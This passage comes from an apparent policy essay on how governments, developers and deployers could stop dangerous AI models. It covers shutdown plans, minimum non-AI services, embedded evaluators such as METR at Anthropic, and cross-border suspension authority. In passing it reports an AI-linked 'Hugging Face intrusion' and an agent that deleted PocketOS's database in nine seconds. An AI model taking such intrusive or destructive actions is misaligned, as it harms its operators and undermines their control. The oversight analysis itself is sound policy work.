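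This would help if a developer refused to act or nobody knew which developer was responsible, as in the first days after the Hugging Face intrusion. But a cloud company may not know which of its customers' programs are involved, and cutting off a whole server, like closing a data centre, could stop unrelated services. The proposal also needs an agency that understands AI systems, and the United States doesn't yet have one in the form Perez imagines.

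The firms would have to agree on a binding plan before the system went into use. For the hospital agent that orders medicines, the hospital might sensibly revoke the agent's access to suppliers before the developer stops the model. If the developer stopped the model first, the program might keep placing orders it had already received from the model. Someone would then have to confirm that each part had stopped and check for orders already placed.

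Voluntary cooperation may not be enough to stop an AI system that several firms run together. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez found no instrument that obliges firms sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it. A binding shutdown plan would help, though it could go out of date whenever a deployer such as a hospital changed a supplier, and small deployers might treat it as paperwork unless they had to rehearse it.

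Perez expects some stops to fail, so the proposals also try to limit the damage. Banks could hold certain transfers before making them final, and software companies could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Recoverable files would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted its database in nine seconds. The law would allow exceptions where delay was dangerous, such as when an emergency drug order would otherwise wait overnight for approval.

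Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to guarantee the public a minimum service without AI. Rules for each sector would set the level, such as enough staff to triage patients or authorise essential payments. A minimum service is easier to maintain than a full replacement, and it makes every suspension less disruptive. It could still fail if it existed only on paper, or if the staff who knew how to provide it had left. Perez would also require the supervising authority to have its own plan for working without AI, so that it doesn't depend on the system it may have to stop.

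A deployer's evidence would also carry more weight. Perez wants hospitals to see how the provider tested a system and to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time. The authority would have to investigate credible evidence of danger and give a reasoned decision by a deadline, rather than simply file the report. The hospital still couldn't suspend the model for everyone else.

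### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer could give regulators evidence that doesn't come from the developer. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading AI company give such evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement unilaterally, and according to Perez, OpenAI made a matching commitment.

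Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this level of access. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it uses it. Apollo has an interest in making this case because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

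Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had started receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

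Anthropic used that right extensively in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted material.

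That is better than a company summarising its own tests, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation. METR said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a model would need to see the evidence, so any law on embedded evaluators should let them show it to officials in confidence.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't provide a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. This is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a less convincing one against giving it access,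 because even an evaluator with no power to stop a model can learn things that outsiders would otherwise miss. If Anthropic expelled METR during a dispute over a dangerous model, the expulsion would also be a warning.

Legislation could correct some of these weaknesses. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The proposal includes a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Perez wants evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the supervising authority. For now, evaluators' access depends on contracts and voluntary promises, and METR has no power to order a suspension.

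### When one country stops a model that others use

Any government can try to stop its own residents from using a hosted model, but usually only the developer's home government can stop its use everywhere. If it does, other governments can't restore access, as foreign users of Mythos 5 found in June 2026.

A home government that counts only its own country's losses will also misjudge when to act. Suppose half of the $2 billion cost of a suspension would fall abroad. If all $100 billion of the potential harm were domestic, the government would suspend the model at a 1% probability of danger, half the social threshold of 2%. If 90% of the harm would fall abroad, it would wait until the probability reached 10%.

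If ten affected countries could each order a worldwide stop, and their governments judged alarms independently with the same error rates as before, at least one would stop a safe model in 40% of false alarms. If all ten had to agree, they would miss 97% of needed stops.

Aviation divides this authority by territory, which is why China could ground the 737 MAX before the United States did. A comparable rule for AI might let the developer's home government order a brief worldwide stop, and then let other governments decide whether their own residents should regain access. But the home government would have to let the developer serve those residents, and it would probably refuse if it feared that foreign users would use the model against it.

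Rasser suggests that the United States and its allies start by recognising each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards and, much later, align their export controls. Allies already depend on American models, and most lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to evaluate them alone. An existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement could be a starting point. This would give allies better information, but recognising an American evaluation wouldn't give them a vote on an American decision to shut down a model.

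Coordination with rivals is harder. Barnett and colleagues describe how governments might jointly halt dangerous AI development by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and placing auditors inside companies. They judge that in-house auditing would need significant work before governments could use it. Amodei welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could carry a warning quickly but wouldn't oblige either government to stop anything.

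Even friendly governments may need to agree on how to stop a single AI agent. A French hospital's agent could use an American model, a program on an Irish server and a German supplier's ordering system, so the plan for stopping it would have to work under the laws of four countries. A more modest agreement could list essential foreign hospitals and emergency services in advance. The home government would leave them connected during a suspension when the danger allowed it, much as the United States let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again while the public version stayed offline.
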